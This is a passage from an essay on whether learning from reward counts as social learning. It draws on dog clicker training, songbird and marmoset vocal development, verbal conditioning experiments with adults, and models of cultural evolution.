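A machine could also raise the requirement as the dog improves. In the puppy experiment on sitting, the trainer followed a written rule that a computer with a posture sensor could apply just as well. A puppy first had to sit for one second. The required time rose by three seconds after three successes in a row and fell by three seconds after two failures in a row.

The Treat & Train is a commercial dispenser that sounds a tone and drops a piece of kibble when a person presses a remote control, so a person decides when to give the reward but a machine delivers it. CattleDog Publishing's *An Odd Request That Appeared Out of the Blue*, an account by its developer, Sophia Yin, describes using it to teach dogs to lie on a rug when visitors come. Six dogs first went through the steps at a training centre, moving on after nine correct responses out of ten and going back a step after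 five or more mistakes. All six finished within eight days. Fifteen unruly dogs then learned from their owners at home, in two to 16 weeks. Food from the machine was often not enough at home. When real visitors were at the door, all but one of the dogs also had to learn that their owner would block the way if they got up.

A trainer also notices things that a posture sensor misses. TensorFlow's *Autonomous Dog Training with Companion* (2020), a developer's account of a training machine, lists questions that human trainers ask themselves, such as whether the dog is paying attention, cares about food or already knows a command. The developers turned to machine learning to answer these questions, so they evidently thought that a trainer's job involved more than good timing and that a machine could do much of it.

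For simple postures, then, a machine could probably replace the trainer, but that doesn't make learning from a trainer asocial. A scented wad of cotton could replace Galef's demonstrator rats, yet nobody concludes that rats learn asocially when they smell a real companion's breath.

### Choosing one act out of 64

The trainer also chooses the target. Suppose a dog can do 64 different things in a room, and the trainer has picked one of them. To the dog, each is equally likely to be the right one. A click means yes and silence means no, so each answer can at best halve the number of possibilities. Since 2⁶ = 64, the dog needs at least six answers on average to identify the act, though a lucky guess may find it sooner.

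How many tries a real dog needs depends on how the trainer divides the task. If the trainer clicks only for the finished act and the dog tries things at random, it will need 64 tries on average. Suppose instead that the trainer divides the task into six steps, each of which rules out half of the remaining acts. The dog might first have to face the cabinet, then stand close to it, and so on. If the dog keeps doing whatever earned the last click and otherwise tries things at random, each step takes two tries on average, or 12 for all six. Real dogs seldom learn from a single click, so the true numbers are higher, but the trainer's plan still reduces the number of tries. Similarly, a companion in the simulation by Lind and colleagues saved a learner time by letting it start partway through a task.

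A bird looking for food in one of 64 places also needs six answers, so the six answers don't by themselves make Agnes's learning social. The bird's answers depend on where the food is, while Agnes's depended on which trick Roddy had asked for. She could have explored the apartment for a year without finding that running up the wall produced beef, because it did so only after Roddy had asked for that trick and Skinner had agreed to reward it. By the end, her behaviour reflected Roddy's choice, although he never showed her what he wanted.

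An automatic trainer can work without a person choosing the particular behavior it rewards. In *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping*, Berardi, Lan and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to find a hidden target circle with a computer mouse, under an automatic shaping procedure. The target's position was random, so what the participants learned about it did not reflect anybody's preference. The harness that rewards sitting, by contrast, applied its engineers' decision that the dog should sit, even though a machine detected the behavior and delivered the reward in the trainer's place.

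Fugazza and Miklósi's reason therefore supports a narrower claim than their label suggests. The dog learns by its own trial and error, and a machine could deliver the rewards, but the trainer or the machine's programmer chooses which behaviour to reward. By the content criterion, that choice is a reason to call the learning social, at least if it can count as information that the person had.

### Trainers as teachers

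Biologists' definitions of teaching start from what the tutor does, and they fit a clicker trainer rather well. Caro and Hauser proposed the best-known one in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (1992). They wanted to separate teaching from "other forms of social learning" in which the instructor takes no active part, so they counted teaching as a kind of social learning. Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues quote the definition in full in *Lessons from animal teaching* (2008). A tutor must change its behaviour only in the presence of a naive pupil, to its own disadvantage or at least without immediate benefit to itself, and the pupil must learn something sooner or better as a result. The tutor may set an example or provide experience, but it can also teach if it "encourages or punishes" what the pupil does. Caro and Hauser called teaching by encouragement or punishment *coaching*.

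Caro and Hauser had animals such as cats and cheetahs in mind, but a dog trainer also meets their conditions. The trainer clicks and feeds only when there is a dog to train, doing so takes time and food, and the dog learns an act it would probably never have learned alone. An owner who wants a dog to stay on its rug gains something too, but only once the dog has learned, and Caro and Hauser rule out only immediate benefits.

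This kind of teaching is also called *evaluative feedback*, in which the teacher approves or disapproves of what the learner does. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* places it at the first of five levels of intentional teaching. The anthropologist Michelle Kline also includes it among her five proposed types of teaching, according to a summary of her work, *taxonomies for teaching and learning* (2014).

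Researchers disagree about whether a teacher must intend to teach. *The cultural evolution of teaching* contrasts the functional definition, which evolutionary biologists favour, with one common among psychologists, which requires the intention to help another learn. The dispute matters far more for meerkats and ants than for dog trainers, who plainly intend their dogs to learn. Dog training fits the functional definition less easily. Hoppitt and colleagues think of teaching as behaviour *adapted* to pass on knowledge and skills, and Skinner could not pass on a skill at running up walls because he had none. He did know which act would earn the beef, but whether that is enough depends on how broadly one understands "knowledge". The content criterion raised the same difficulty in the case of the dog in the kitchen.

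Calling the trainer a teacher does not contradict Fugazza and Miklósi's account of how the dog learns. Kline's *How to learn about teaching* describes a kind of teaching in which the teacher creates "opportunities for asocial learning" that the pupil would not otherwise have. In her example from Fiji, a four-year-old boy seemed to know how to draw water from a well but was not strong enough to pull the rope alone. His uncle taught him by helping him pull and letting him practise, though the job took longer and more water spilled.

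Hoppitt and colleagues generalize this separation by proposing to describe the tutor's activity and the pupil's learning process independently, since both are needed to fully explain how information passes from tutor to pupil. Under their scheme, clicker training can combine active teaching by the trainer with trial-and-error learning by the dog. Fugazza and Miklósi named the method after what the dog does, whereas a name based on Caro and Hauser's definition would refer to what the trainer does.

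## Young birds, monkeys and babies whose sounds are shaped by others' reactions

When a young male cowbird sings, a female flicks her wing at some of his songs, and he goes on singing those. Female cowbirds do not sing, so she cannot have shown him how. Researchers have found similar learning in zebra finches, marmoset monkeys and human babies. They usually call it social, even though the female cowbird's role looks much like that of a clicker trainer teaching a dog. Unlike the trainer, though, she probably has not decided beforehand what he should learn.

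### How silent females influence a male's song

Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, so the young grow up without their own parents. Males court with a song that lasts about a second and differs from region to region. The psychologists Meredith West and Andrew King were puzzled that males from North Carolina did not develop normal song if they grew up with females from Texas, as West recalled in an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting West and King 1988*. According to *Learning to Sing*, these males sang with a Texas twang. Most researchers then believed that birds learn their songs by imitation, but the Texas females had given the males nothing to imitate.

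West and King kept each male with two females in a soundproof chamber and filmed them. In March 1987 they slowed down a tape and saw that after certain songs, a female flicked a wing away from her body, a movement they had missed at normal speed. They called it a wing stroke and published the finding in 1988. They also tested whether the songs that drew wing strokes were good for courtship. A female that is ready to breed takes up a mating posture when she hears an effective song, even from a loudspeaker. Sturdy and Nicoladis report in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (2017) that songs that had drawn wing strokes produced more of these postures than other songs did.

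Females influence a male's song by reacting to him as he practises. He tries out various songs, and females ignore most of them. Occasionally a female responds with a wing stroke or a gape, in which she arches her head and quickly opens and closes her beak. The male may then leap off his perch, hop towards her and sing the same song again. West, King and Goldstein (2003), in *Singing, socializing, and the music effect*, suspect that the reactions make such an impression on him because they are rare. He seems to remember which songs drew reactions, and he keeps them. Suppose he practises ten songs and keeps five, which is about the number an adult male sings. There are 252 possible sets of five, and females can affect which one he ends up with even though they have never sung themselves.

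The songs he chooses from must have another source. The males in the 1988 experiment were wild birds, caught before they were 50 days old, so they may already have heard adult males. Hearing them would not explain why the young males kept the songs that the females in their chamber liked. West and colleagues are less sure what a wing stroke rewards. It may strengthen one song, or the habit of repeating whatever has just worked.

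Smith, King and West (2000), in *A role of her own*, housed young males from South Dakota with females from either South Dakota or Indiana. Females from both places prefer songs from their own area. The males with South Dakota females settled on a fixed song and cut back their practice earlier, and their songs worked better when the researchers played them to females. West and colleagues add that males get more wing strokes and gapes from local females. How close the females stayed to a male over the winter also predicted how mature and effective his song became, so their company may have helped him as well as their reactions.

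A male can have an effective song and still be bad at courtship. *The Presumption of Sociality* (King, West and White, 2002) reports that males housed all winter with only females developed effective songs, but in the breeding season they generally ignored females and sang to one another. A female cannot get away in a small chamber, so perhaps these males never learned that they had to approach one. West told Sridhar that the chambers were very unnatural and that it would be better to test the effect in flocks.

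Males in the wild also hear other males. For *Birds of a song sing together* (2025), Magdaleno, Zaratzian and colleagues recorded more than 5,000 songs from 12 adult males caught in Santa Barbara. The males most often sang the songs they shared with the most other males, and earlier experiments found that shared songs excite females more. Young males also replace many of their unshared songs with shared ones after their first breeding season. Female reactions could produce this pattern, but so could copying older males. The 12 males favoured shared songs when singing to males as well as to females, so they were not simply adjusting to a female audience.

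### Separating the reaction from the company

Besides reacting to songs, a female in the chamber may calm or excite a young male, and either could improve his singing. Company affected learning even when no bird gave the feedback in *Social context affects sequence modification learning in birdsong*, where researchers used unwelcome noise to train six adult male Bengalese finches to change the order of the sounds in their songs.

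Researchers can rule out such effects with a yoked control. They compare a learner that gets reactions to its own behaviour with another that gets as many reactions, but at unrelated times. Suppose a mother smiles after 80 per cent of her baby's sounds and never otherwise. A yoked baby gets the same number of smiles, but a smile is about as likely when it has been silent as when it has just made a sound. Both babies have a friendly mother with them, so if the first baby improves more, the reason must be the link between its sounds and its mother's smiles.

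A yoked control cannot show that the reaction has to be social, because both learners get reactions from another individual. It also cannot show what would happen with no reactions at all. Smiles at random moments might confuse a baby, and then part of the difference between the groups would arise because the smiles hindered the control babies.

Samantha Carouso-Peck and Michael Goldstein used a yoked control in *Female Social Feedback Reveals Non-imitative Mechanisms of Vocal Learning in Zebra Finches* (2019). Young male zebra finches learn their song from an adult male, often their father, and females do not sing. A Cornell University release republished by Technology Networks, *Psychologists solve mystery of songbird learning*, describes nine pairs of brothers. One brother in each pair saw a video of a female fluffing her feathers, a sign of arousal, in response to his practice song. The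 other saw the video at times unrelated to his own singing. The birds whose songs triggered the video later sang more like the adult male.

Accounts of this experiment disagree about whether the video depended on how well the young bird sang. According to Technology Networks, it played when his song matched his father's. According to The Scientist's *Image of the Day*, the feedback did not reflect the quality of the song. If the first account is right, the video marked the better attempts, as a trainer's click does. If the second is right, it could not have done that, but it might have encouraged the bird to practise or pay attention, and he would have improved by matching his song to the one he remembered.

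Goldstein, King and West had already extended the idea from cowbirds to babies in 2003. Science News' *Babble Rousers* describes their experiment with 30 babies, averaging eight months old. Each baby first played with its mother for 10 minutes. For the next 10 minutes, half of the mothers smiled, moved closer and touched the baby as soon as it made a sound, but did not speak. The other mothers did the same things when instructed through headphones, which was usually not right after a sound. The babies who got prompt reactions began to produce more syllables such as "da" and "gu". They also breathed more deeply as they babbled, which made their sounds clearer and less nasal.

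These babies were still ahead in the final 10 minutes, although babies in both groups made fewer sounds by then. Sturdy and Nicoladis call this period an extinction phase, the usual term for a period when rewards have stopped. But the mothers could play as they liked, so they may well have kept rewarding their babies. The result doesn't show how long the improvement would last without reactions.

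Babies also learn from non-social reactions. Keren-Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021), in *Did I just do that?*, let six-month-olds make colourful shapes appear on an iPad by making sounds. The babies made sounds more often within a single five-minute session. The mothers' reactions not only made babies more vocal but also made their sounds more like speech.

The timing of adults' speech matters even when it gives a baby something to copy. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), mothers of babies aged nine and a half months spoke to them either in response to their babbling or at unrelated times. According to the summary in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, babies who heard clear vowels in response to their babbling made more such vowels, and babies who heard words that combined consonants and vowels made more such syllables.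 Babies who heard speech at unrelated times did not take up their mothers' patterns. Babies of this age may be especially alert to timing, since a 2026 review, *Evolutionary Background of Precise Vocal–Respiratory Temporal Coordination in Human Infants*, reports that from about six months babies increasingly time their own sounds to fit those of adults.

### Reactions that the learner hears

A young male zebra finch may learn from a female's short calls as well as from what he sees. Bistere, Gomez-Guzman and colleagues (2024), in *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches*, raised young males either alone or with an adult female. Every male could peck a key to hear the same artificial song. The median similarity to that song was 46 per cent for the 18 males raised with a female and 28 per cent for the 15 raised alone. This comparison has no yoked control, so the female's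 company could account for the whole difference.

Bistere and colleagues then recorded the females' calls while five other young males practised. With three of the males, the female called more during his songs as he grew older, and these males reached similarities of 42 to 73 per cent. The other two, whose females' calls did not increase, reached only 19 to 29 per cent, no better than males that had never heard the song. If the calls had nothing to do with learning, the three males with increasing calls would still be the three best learners one time in ten. Even if the link is real, it may exist because females call more at a male who already sings well. One female lived first with a good learner and later with a poor one, and her calls increased only with the good one.

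The same team found cells that could carry the effect in a brain area birds need for singing. When young males heard a recorded female call, cells there fired about 6.6 times a second, compared with 3.6 in silence. Some of these cells also responded to calls in adults, but they responded during the bird's own singing only in young birds. So a female's call can reach the brain's song circuits while a young male practises, but this does not prove that it changes what he learns.

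Marmosets are small monkeys whose infants' noisy cries develop into clear, adult-sounding contact calls, known as phees, in their first two months. Takahashi, Liao and Ghazanfar (2017), in *Vocal learning via social reinforcement by infant marmoset monkeys*, gave twins different amounts of feedback during this period. According to The Transmitter, they played a parent's phee one second after one twin's cries, while the other twin got fewer replies after varying delays. Most sessions included half an hour of playback, according to *A mechanism for punctuating equilibria during mammalian vocal development*, and the infants spent about 23 hours a day with their families. The twin given more feedback, chosen at random, produced mature calls sooner, and differences in growth did not explain why.

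That is a large effect for half an hour a day. But the other twin was not a strict yoked control, because the replies it heard were fewer as well as badly timed. Some of the difference could come from hearing more phees, since these are also examples of the call the infants were learning.

The same group had tested for imitation in *Early development of turn-taking with parents shapes vocal acoustics*, a study of natural exchanges between infants and parents. An infant's calls sound more adult just after a parent has called, which may be due to the timing of the parent's call rather than imitation. The noisiness and length of the infant's calls rise and fall about every ten seconds, and the researchers found that parents tend to call at one particular point in this cycle. This weakens the case for imitation within a single exchange, but infants could still learn from their parents' example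 over weeks.

Gultekin and Hage (2017), in *Limiting parental feedback disrupts vocal development in marmoset monkeys*, studied what happens when parental feedback mostly stops by comparing two litters from the same parents. In one litter, two monkeys stayed with their parents. In the other, a caretaker raised one male by hand, and his two siblings left the parents at three months to live with him. The monkeys that stayed with their parents made only adult calls at seven months. The three separated monkeys were heavier at 13 months than the others had been at seven, but they still cried and babbled like infants.

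Separation removed much more than the parents' replies, as Gultekin and Hage acknowledge. They hope that 13,582 recorded calls make up for having only five monkeys, but more calls from the same five cannot show whether another litter would develop the same way. The separated monkeys could make every adult type of call but had failed to drop their old ones, which suggests that the learning affected was dropping old sounds rather than acquiring new ones. This resembles how the male cowbird learns, by picking from songs he can already sing.

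Learners also prompt many of the reactions themselves. Pups of the greater sac-winged bat babble near their mothers, and *Maternal behavior influences vocal practice and learning processes* (2025) reports that the mothers' behaviour affects how much the pups practise. But the pups start about 80 per cent of the interactions, usually by crawling towards the mother as they babble.

### A social name for something like clicker training

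Carouso-Peck and Goldstein call the zebra finches' learning *socially guided vocal learning*. Goldstein told Science News that the babies' improvement was "a basic type of social learning", and King and colleagues use the same term for cowbirds. Other terms are closer to those a dog trainer would use. *Developmental ecology* (2011) describes "social shaping" in cowbirds, and Takahashi's 2019 commentary on the zebra finch experiment, *Vocal Learning*, is subtitled "Shaping by Social Reinforcement".

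Sturdy and Nicoladis regard the babies' improvement as a clear example of operant conditioning, with the mother's smile as the reinforcer. They want researchers to rule out operant conditioning before proposing any other way of learning language. Learning by operant conditioning can still be called social, although Fugazza and Miklósi call clicker training individual learning because the dog learns by trial and error.

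The likeness to clicker training is strongest in cowbirds, because a female reacts to only some songs, much as a trainer clicks for only some movements. It is weaker in babies, because the mothers were told to respond to their babies' sounds, not only to the more mature ones. If a smile strengthens whatever came before it, the babies should have made more sounds of every kind. Instead, their sounds became more mature. Perhaps the mothers responded more warmly to mature sounds without noticing, or perhaps babies breathe more deeply when they enjoy an exchange, and so make more mature sounds. The marmosets raise the same difficulty. More feedback made their calls mature sooner but did not make them call more overall, which one would expect if the replies simply rewarded calling. The psychologist Michael Owren also told Science News that he doubted birds and babies learn by a common mechanism,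 since cowbirds may have a specialized one.

These differences don't explain the labels, because the researchers call the learning social in cowbirds too. The labels may differ because cowbirds learn from their own species while dogs learn from people, although Heyes's goslings learned socially from a human hand and none of the main definitions requires a shared species.

A female watching a courting male seems more natural than a person with a clicker, but no published definition of social learning mentions naturalness. The best-controlled experiments were also highly artificial, with zebra finches watching a screen and marmosets listening to a loudspeaker.

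Intention looks like a more promising criterion, but it separates at most some cowbirds' learning from that of a dog trained with a click, and it gives no support for treating the babies differently. A female cowbird is presumably not trying to train anyone. West told Sridhar that females in flocks also give wing strokes to recorded songs, when there is no male to instruct. Because females don't reserve the wing stroke for pupils, it isn't teaching by Caro and Hauser's definition, whereas a dog trainer's click is. Heyes's strict definition of 2012 supports a distinction of this kind, since it excludes deliberate communication. But it also excludes evolved signals, and a wing stroke could be one even if the female intends nothing by it. Nobody has yet shown whether the wing stroke evolved as a signal or is just a by-product of her excitement. The mothers in the babbling experiment smiled on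 instruction, so their reactions were as deliberate as a trainer's click.

Matching what others prefer, the remaining candidate, doesn't distinguish these learners from a trained dog, which also ends up doing what its trainer prefers. Male cowbirds end up with songs that females like, and *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* argues that conditioning, together with an early awareness of other minds, leads babies to take up their caretakers' preferences. The similarity definition that Miklósi used in 2009 doesn't separate these learners from the dog either, because female cowbirds don't sing, so a male's song can't become more like theirs.

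The content criterion does separate the cowbird from the dog, because the females' preferences matter beyond the training. A male cowbird learns which songs excite females, and these songs also work on females he has never met. They would work even if no female had ever reacted to him, whereas sitting earns a dog a biscuit only because a person has arranged it. For this reason, Kendal's wording and the weaker requirement that Heyes set in 2012 fit the cowbird better than the dog, though neither author makes this distinction.

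Hoppitt and Laland's stricter term, social transmission, does not cover the male's song, because the female never acquired a song to pass on. It may cover her preference, however. West told Sridhar that females living in flocks appear to learn which songs to prefer by watching other females' wing strokes. The same wing strokes could then spread a preference among females, who learn it by observation, and shape the males' songs to match it through reward.

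## People whose speech changes with a listener's approval

Adults, like young cowbirds and babbling babies, change what they say when others react to it. American psychologists of the 1940s and 1950s explained such changes by reward. They called a nod or a murmur of agreement a *social reinforcer*, and Neal Miller and John Dollard, in their 1941 book *Social Learning and Imitation*, argued that animals and people learn even to imitate because they are rewarded for it. Their "social learning" was therefore based on reward, while later researchers on animals usually used the term for learning based on observation.

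### Rats fed for following a leader

In Miller and Dollard's experiments, which Heyes describes in her 1994 review, a rat watched another rat, the leader, enter one arm of a T-shaped maze. The watching rat then chose an arm and got food if it chose the same one as the leader. Over many trials, the rats came to follow their leaders. Miller and Dollard called this *matched-dependent behaviour* and treated the leader as a discriminative stimulus, a cue to which response will be rewarded on that trial.

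The leader showed the rat which way to go, and the experimenter rewarded it for going that way. These roles are independent, because an experimenter could instead feed rats for avoiding the leader's arm. Heyes mentions a researcher who trained pigeons to attend either to a light of the colour another pigeon had pecked or to a light of a different colour. One individual can also play both roles. In "Do as I do", the owner demonstrates an act and then rewards the dog for copying it.

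Heyes does not count matched-dependent behaviour as social learning, because the leader affected the rat's choice only while the leader was present. She does count what rats learned in a later experiment by Russell Church. He fed rats for following leaders and then put a red light in whichever arm of the maze the leader entered. When he took the leaders away, the rats kept choosing the arm with the light.

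In her objection, Heyes considers only the leader. But the experimenter's food built the habit of following, which lasted from trial to trial. If the experimenter counts as a social partner, learning to follow was social by Heyes's own general definition. However, the experimenter supplied the food by a fixed rule, which is closer to baiting a food well than to judging whether a dog has sat properly.

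### A murmur after plural nouns

Later experiments tested approval alone, without a leader. Joel Greenspoon was a graduate student at Indiana University when Skinner chaired its psychology department. At the time, many therapists followed Carl Rogers in trying not to direct their clients. According to behavioranalysishistory's *Greenspoon, Joel*, Greenspoon argued that these therapists' "um-hmm" reinforced what their clients did.

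In *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds on the frequency of two responses*, Greenspoon (1955) asked people to say individual words in any order and murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. Dixon (1966) recounts in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* that these people said significantly more plural nouns than a control group that heard no murmur. Greenspoon interviewed everyone briefly afterwards and excluded from his analysis those who had noticed the connection between the murmur and plural nouns.

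He also tried "huh-uh". *Relationship of Generalization to Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* (Thaver, 1966) reports that it had no effect, but other accounts report that it made people say plural nouns less often.

### Agreeing with a friend's opinions

Verplanck, in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955), used the method outside the laboratory. Seventeen of his students each held one or two conversations of at least half an hour with people who did not know they were in an experiment. Most of these 24 people were friends or roommates, but they also included a date, an uncle and a stranger. The topics ranged from Marxism to the pianist Liberace.

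The students counted a statement as an opinion only if it began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe". They tallied opinions with doodles or with marks in the margin of a book. With 17 people, the student gave no approval for ten minutes, then agreed with or paraphrased every opinion for ten minutes, and finally met opinions with silence or disagreement. With the other seven, the student gave approval in the first and last periods and withheld it in between, to check whether opinions became more common in the middle of a conversation regardless of approval.

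| Ten-minute period | 17 people | Median share of opinions | Seven people | Median share of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No approval | 32% | Agreement | 57% |
| Second | Agreement or paraphrase | 56% | No approval | 30% |
| Third | Silence or disagreement | 33% | Agreement | 60% |

All 24 people gave a larger share of opinions when the student began to approve. If approval had no effect and each person's share was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 24 rising would be (1/2)²⁴, or about one in 17 million. People did not talk significantly more overall. The median rate among the 17 stayed between five and six statements a minute, so a typical speaker went from about 17 opinions in ten minutes to about 32, then back to 17.

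The main weakness is that the students did the counting themselves, knowing what result Verplanck expected, and only one made a tape recording. Verplanck dismissed the possibility that they had invented data. He also doubted that suggestion had affected what they heard as an opinion, though he said recordings could settle this. Later experiments suggested that an experimenter's expectations can partly determine the outcome of such studies, so the odds of one in 17 million rule out luck but not biased counting.

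None of the 24 people showed any sign of knowing about the experiment. Someone to whom Verplanck had just described it successfully tried it on him, and he didn't notice. But a person can be unaware of the experiment and still see that a friend is enjoying their opinions. When the students began to disagree, some people changed the subject and others "marshalled the facts". Those who produced facts seem to have been answering someone who doubted them, not just reacting to the loss of a reward.

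### Skinner's definition of verbal behaviour

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner proposed that behaviour is verbal if other people provide its reinforcement. A thirsty man who pours himself water gets it by acting on the jug, but if he asks for water, he gets it only because someone else acts. By this definition, a gesture or pressing a buzzer for a nurse can also be verbal.

The definition is broad enough to include laboratory animals whose reinforcement comes from an experimenter, an odd consequence that Skinner accepts in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* (2025), an extended edition of the book. He writes that the animal and the experimenter "comprise a small but genuine verbal community". He also includes animals rewarded by an apparatus, if somebody designed it to respond much as a listener would, so the dog in the kitchen and the dog in the sensor harness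 would both qualify.

In a later passage, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation also reproduces, Skinner narrowed the definition by requiring the listener to respond in ways "conditioned precisely in order to reinforce the behavior of the speaker". English speakers meet this condition because others have taught them to hand over the water when someone says "water". A professional dog trainer also meets it, having learned to click at the right moment. A female cowbird probably does not, because nobody has trained her to flick her wing at good songs.

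Skinner was defining a kind of behaviour, not a kind of learning, so he does not say whether the dog learned socially. But his definition includes a role for the person with the biscuit, which definitions based on observation leave out. He distinguishes talking to someone from other ways of affecting them by the listener's training.

### Whether people had worked out what the experimenter wanted

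Greenspoon and Verplanck took their results to show that approval strengthens whatever a speaker has just said, even if the speaker doesn't notice. Other psychologists suspected that people had worked out what the experimenter wanted. If so, "mmm-hmm" was evidence about what the experimenter had in mind, like "warmer" in a children's guessing game, and the speaker gained information that the experimenter already had, as the content criterion requires. If approval instead works without being understood, it resembles the frog's prey, and it matters much less that the approval comes from a person.

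Don Dulany repeated Greenspoon's experiment in 1961 and questioned people more closely. Dixon reports that nobody could say that the murmur followed plural nouns. But 34 people thought the experimenter was studying their associations, and 11 of them thought the murmur meant they should stay in the same category. Those 11 increased their use of plural nouns the most. The other 23 increased theirs moderately, and people with no such idea did no better than a control group.

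A wrong idea about what earns approval can work because it often leads to the right words. Somebody who says "diamonds", hears a murmur of approval and decides to stick to jewels may go on to say "rubies" and "emeralds", which are also plural. This person has learned something from the experimenter's reaction and now does what the experimenter wants, but is mistaken about what that is. On the content criterion, they have at most part of the experimenter's information.

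In 1962 Dulany separated three things people might report: what the reward seemed to follow, what they thought they were supposed to do, and what they intended to do. He predicted that intention would matter most, because knowing the rule affects behavior only if a person decides to act on it. The correlations with performance were 0.36 for the first report, 0.57 for the second and 0.71 for the third. But people gave these reports afterward, and they may have inferred their intentions from what they remembered doing.

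Charles Spielberger and his students, including L. Douglas DeNike, used a simpler task that C. Taffel had introduced in 1955. Each card shows a verb and six pronouns, and the person makes up a sentence that uses the verb and starts with one of the pronouns. After 20 cards, the experimenter begins to say "good" whenever the sentence starts with "I" or "we". Thaver notes that 29 of 31 studies in an earlier review of such research had found no evidence of awareness. Spielberger attributed this to short interviews. In his group's experiments, people who seemed unaware in a brief interview could often state the rule in a longer one. Participants used a pronoun more often only if they knew it earned approval, and the increase came at about the point where they said they had caught on.

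Spielberger's group also told some people to get the experimenter to say "good" as often as possible, and these people used the rewarded words more. This suggests they used their knowledge to get something they wanted. A behaviourist could answer that the instruction simply made "good" more rewarding, as hunger makes food more rewarding.

### The behaviourists' replies

The behaviourists' best objection was that long interviews can create the awareness they are meant to detect. Greenspoon argued that questions may lead people to review what they said and only then discover the pattern. Thaver adds that with enough questions, even people whose speech had not changed might state the rule, especially if it was simple.

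In *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962), Verplanck proposed that stating a rule is itself behaviour that reward can strengthen, separately from the behaviour the rule describes. He had students sort picture cards into two piles, with single objects on the right and groups on the left, and say before each card what rule they were following. Once they had mastered the task, he began saying "wrong" after four of every ten correct responses. Students whom he rewarded for placing cards correctly then placed 71.8 per cent of them correctly, but stated a rule that would reliably work on only 48.4 per cent of trials. He concluded that the stated rules did not fully control the sorting.

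Dixon reports that Dulany later showed this result to be a statistical artefact, and arithmetic supports this. With only two piles, a student following a useless rule would still place about half the cards correctly. If students always followed the rule they stated, they would get 48.4 per cent right through good rules and about half of the remaining 51.6 per cent by luck. The total is roughly 74 per cent, close to what Verplanck observed.

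Researchers also tried giving people less chance to think. Dixon and William Oakes filled the pauses between trials with a demanding colour-naming task. People who named colours learned as much as those who had the pauses free, but their learning was no longer correlated with how much they could report. Thaver, whom Oakes supervised, also found that approval changed the verbs chosen by people who seemed unaware of the rule, although awareness still made a significant difference. In her experiment, however, naming colours affected neither learning nor awareness, so it is unclear how well the task prevents people from thinking. Some of the subjects who seemed unaware may also have had a partly correct idea like the one about jewels.

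### How the dispute was left

Neither side conceded, but the evidence increasingly favoured Dulany and Spielberger. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* (1969) describes a version of Taffel's task that used a new, objective measure of awareness instead of the disputed interviews. In this version, only people who were aware of the rule changed what they said.

In *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, Page (1969) extended the criticism to Pavlovian experiments in which people come to like or dislike nonsense syllables paired with pleasant or unpleasant words. Participants' ratings depended less on whether they had noticed the pairings than on whether they had realized what the experimenter wanted, and Page concluded that they were cooperating with the experimenter.

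William Brewer titled a 1974 chapter "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans". He had sent a preprint to every member of his psychology department in 1972, with a letter, *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, that he later called "extraordinarily naive".

More recently, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008) reported that people could learn from rewards and punishments which choice to make after cues they did not consciously see. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found such learning only when people attended to the place where the hidden cue appeared. But *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022) cites evidence that people do not learn this way when researchers make sure they are unaware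 of the cue.

These experiments do not settle the older question, because Greenspoon's subjects could hear every murmur and were unaware only of the rule behind it. For adults talking to an experimenter, approval probably works mostly as a clue to what the other person wants, and people who want to please act on it. This cannot fully explain how every learner responds to approval, because the eight-month-olds whose babbling matured when their mothers smiled had surely not worked out what the psychologists wanted.

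## Parents who approve or disapprove of what a child does

Parents smile at their babies' babbling even when no psychologist has asked them to, and they praise and scold older children for many other things. Often they are judging behavior they learned about as children. A father who scolds his daughter for picking a certain mushroom may know about it only because his own mother scolded him. If the daughter later scolds her own children for picking it, the family will have avoided the mushroom for four generations without any demonstration.

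Researchers on cultural evolution, who study how customs and skills change as people hand them on, disagree about whether the scolding in such a family itself passes on culture. Some think it does, but in the field's best-known models, reward and punishment only change what people have already acquired from others by other means.

### Reinforcement as a way of revising tradition

Those models come from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) uses methods from population biology to describe culture as a system of inheritance that works alongside genes. They define culture as information that individuals get from others of their own species, by teaching or imitation, and that can affect their phenotypes (their observable traits, including behaviour). The biologist John Maynard Smith quoted this definition in his 1986 review of the book for The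 New York Review of Books and thought that its critical word was "information".

Boyd and Richerson classify reinforcement as individual learning. In the process they call *guided variation*, a person copies a habit from someone else, tries it out, and adjusts it according to the results. The next generation then copies the adjusted habit.

Suppose a farmer learns from her father to sow a crop 10 centimetres deep, though it grows best at 4. If trial and error takes each farmer halfway to the best depth, she will end up sowing at 7 centimetres. Her son, who starts from her habit, will reach 5.5, and his daughter 4.75. Each generation learns the tradition by imitation and then changes it through reinforcement. Maynard Smith pointed out that genes do not work like this, because children do not biologically inherit what their parents have learned. He suspected that such differences would limit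 how much a theory modelled on genetics could explain about culture.

In this example, the farmer's reward is the harvest. It could instead be her father's approval, if he praises her for sowing at ten centimetres and scolds her for sowing shallower. If she cares more about his opinion than about the harvest, she will keep sowing at ten centimetres, and her son will too if she treats him the same way. She still learns from the consequences of her own actions, but the result is the opposite of guided variation, because approval keeps the family at the old depth when the harvest would have led them away from it.

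Haggeo Cadenas argues in *The role of social reinforcement in norm transmission and cultural evolution* (2023) that Boyd and Richerson overlooked this possibility because they considered reinforcement only as a way for individuals to learn for themselves.

### Parents as assessors

Laureano Castro and Miguel Toro had been developing an alternative since the 1990s. In *Hominid cultural transmission and the evolution of language*, Castro, Medina and Toro (2004) ask why human culture accumulates over generations when chimpanzee culture hardly does. Many researchers credit humans' better imitation, but Castro and colleagues think some early ancestor of ours also had to start sorting its own learned behaviour into good and bad. They call such an individual an *assessor*, and it could then approve or disapprove when its offspring did the same things.

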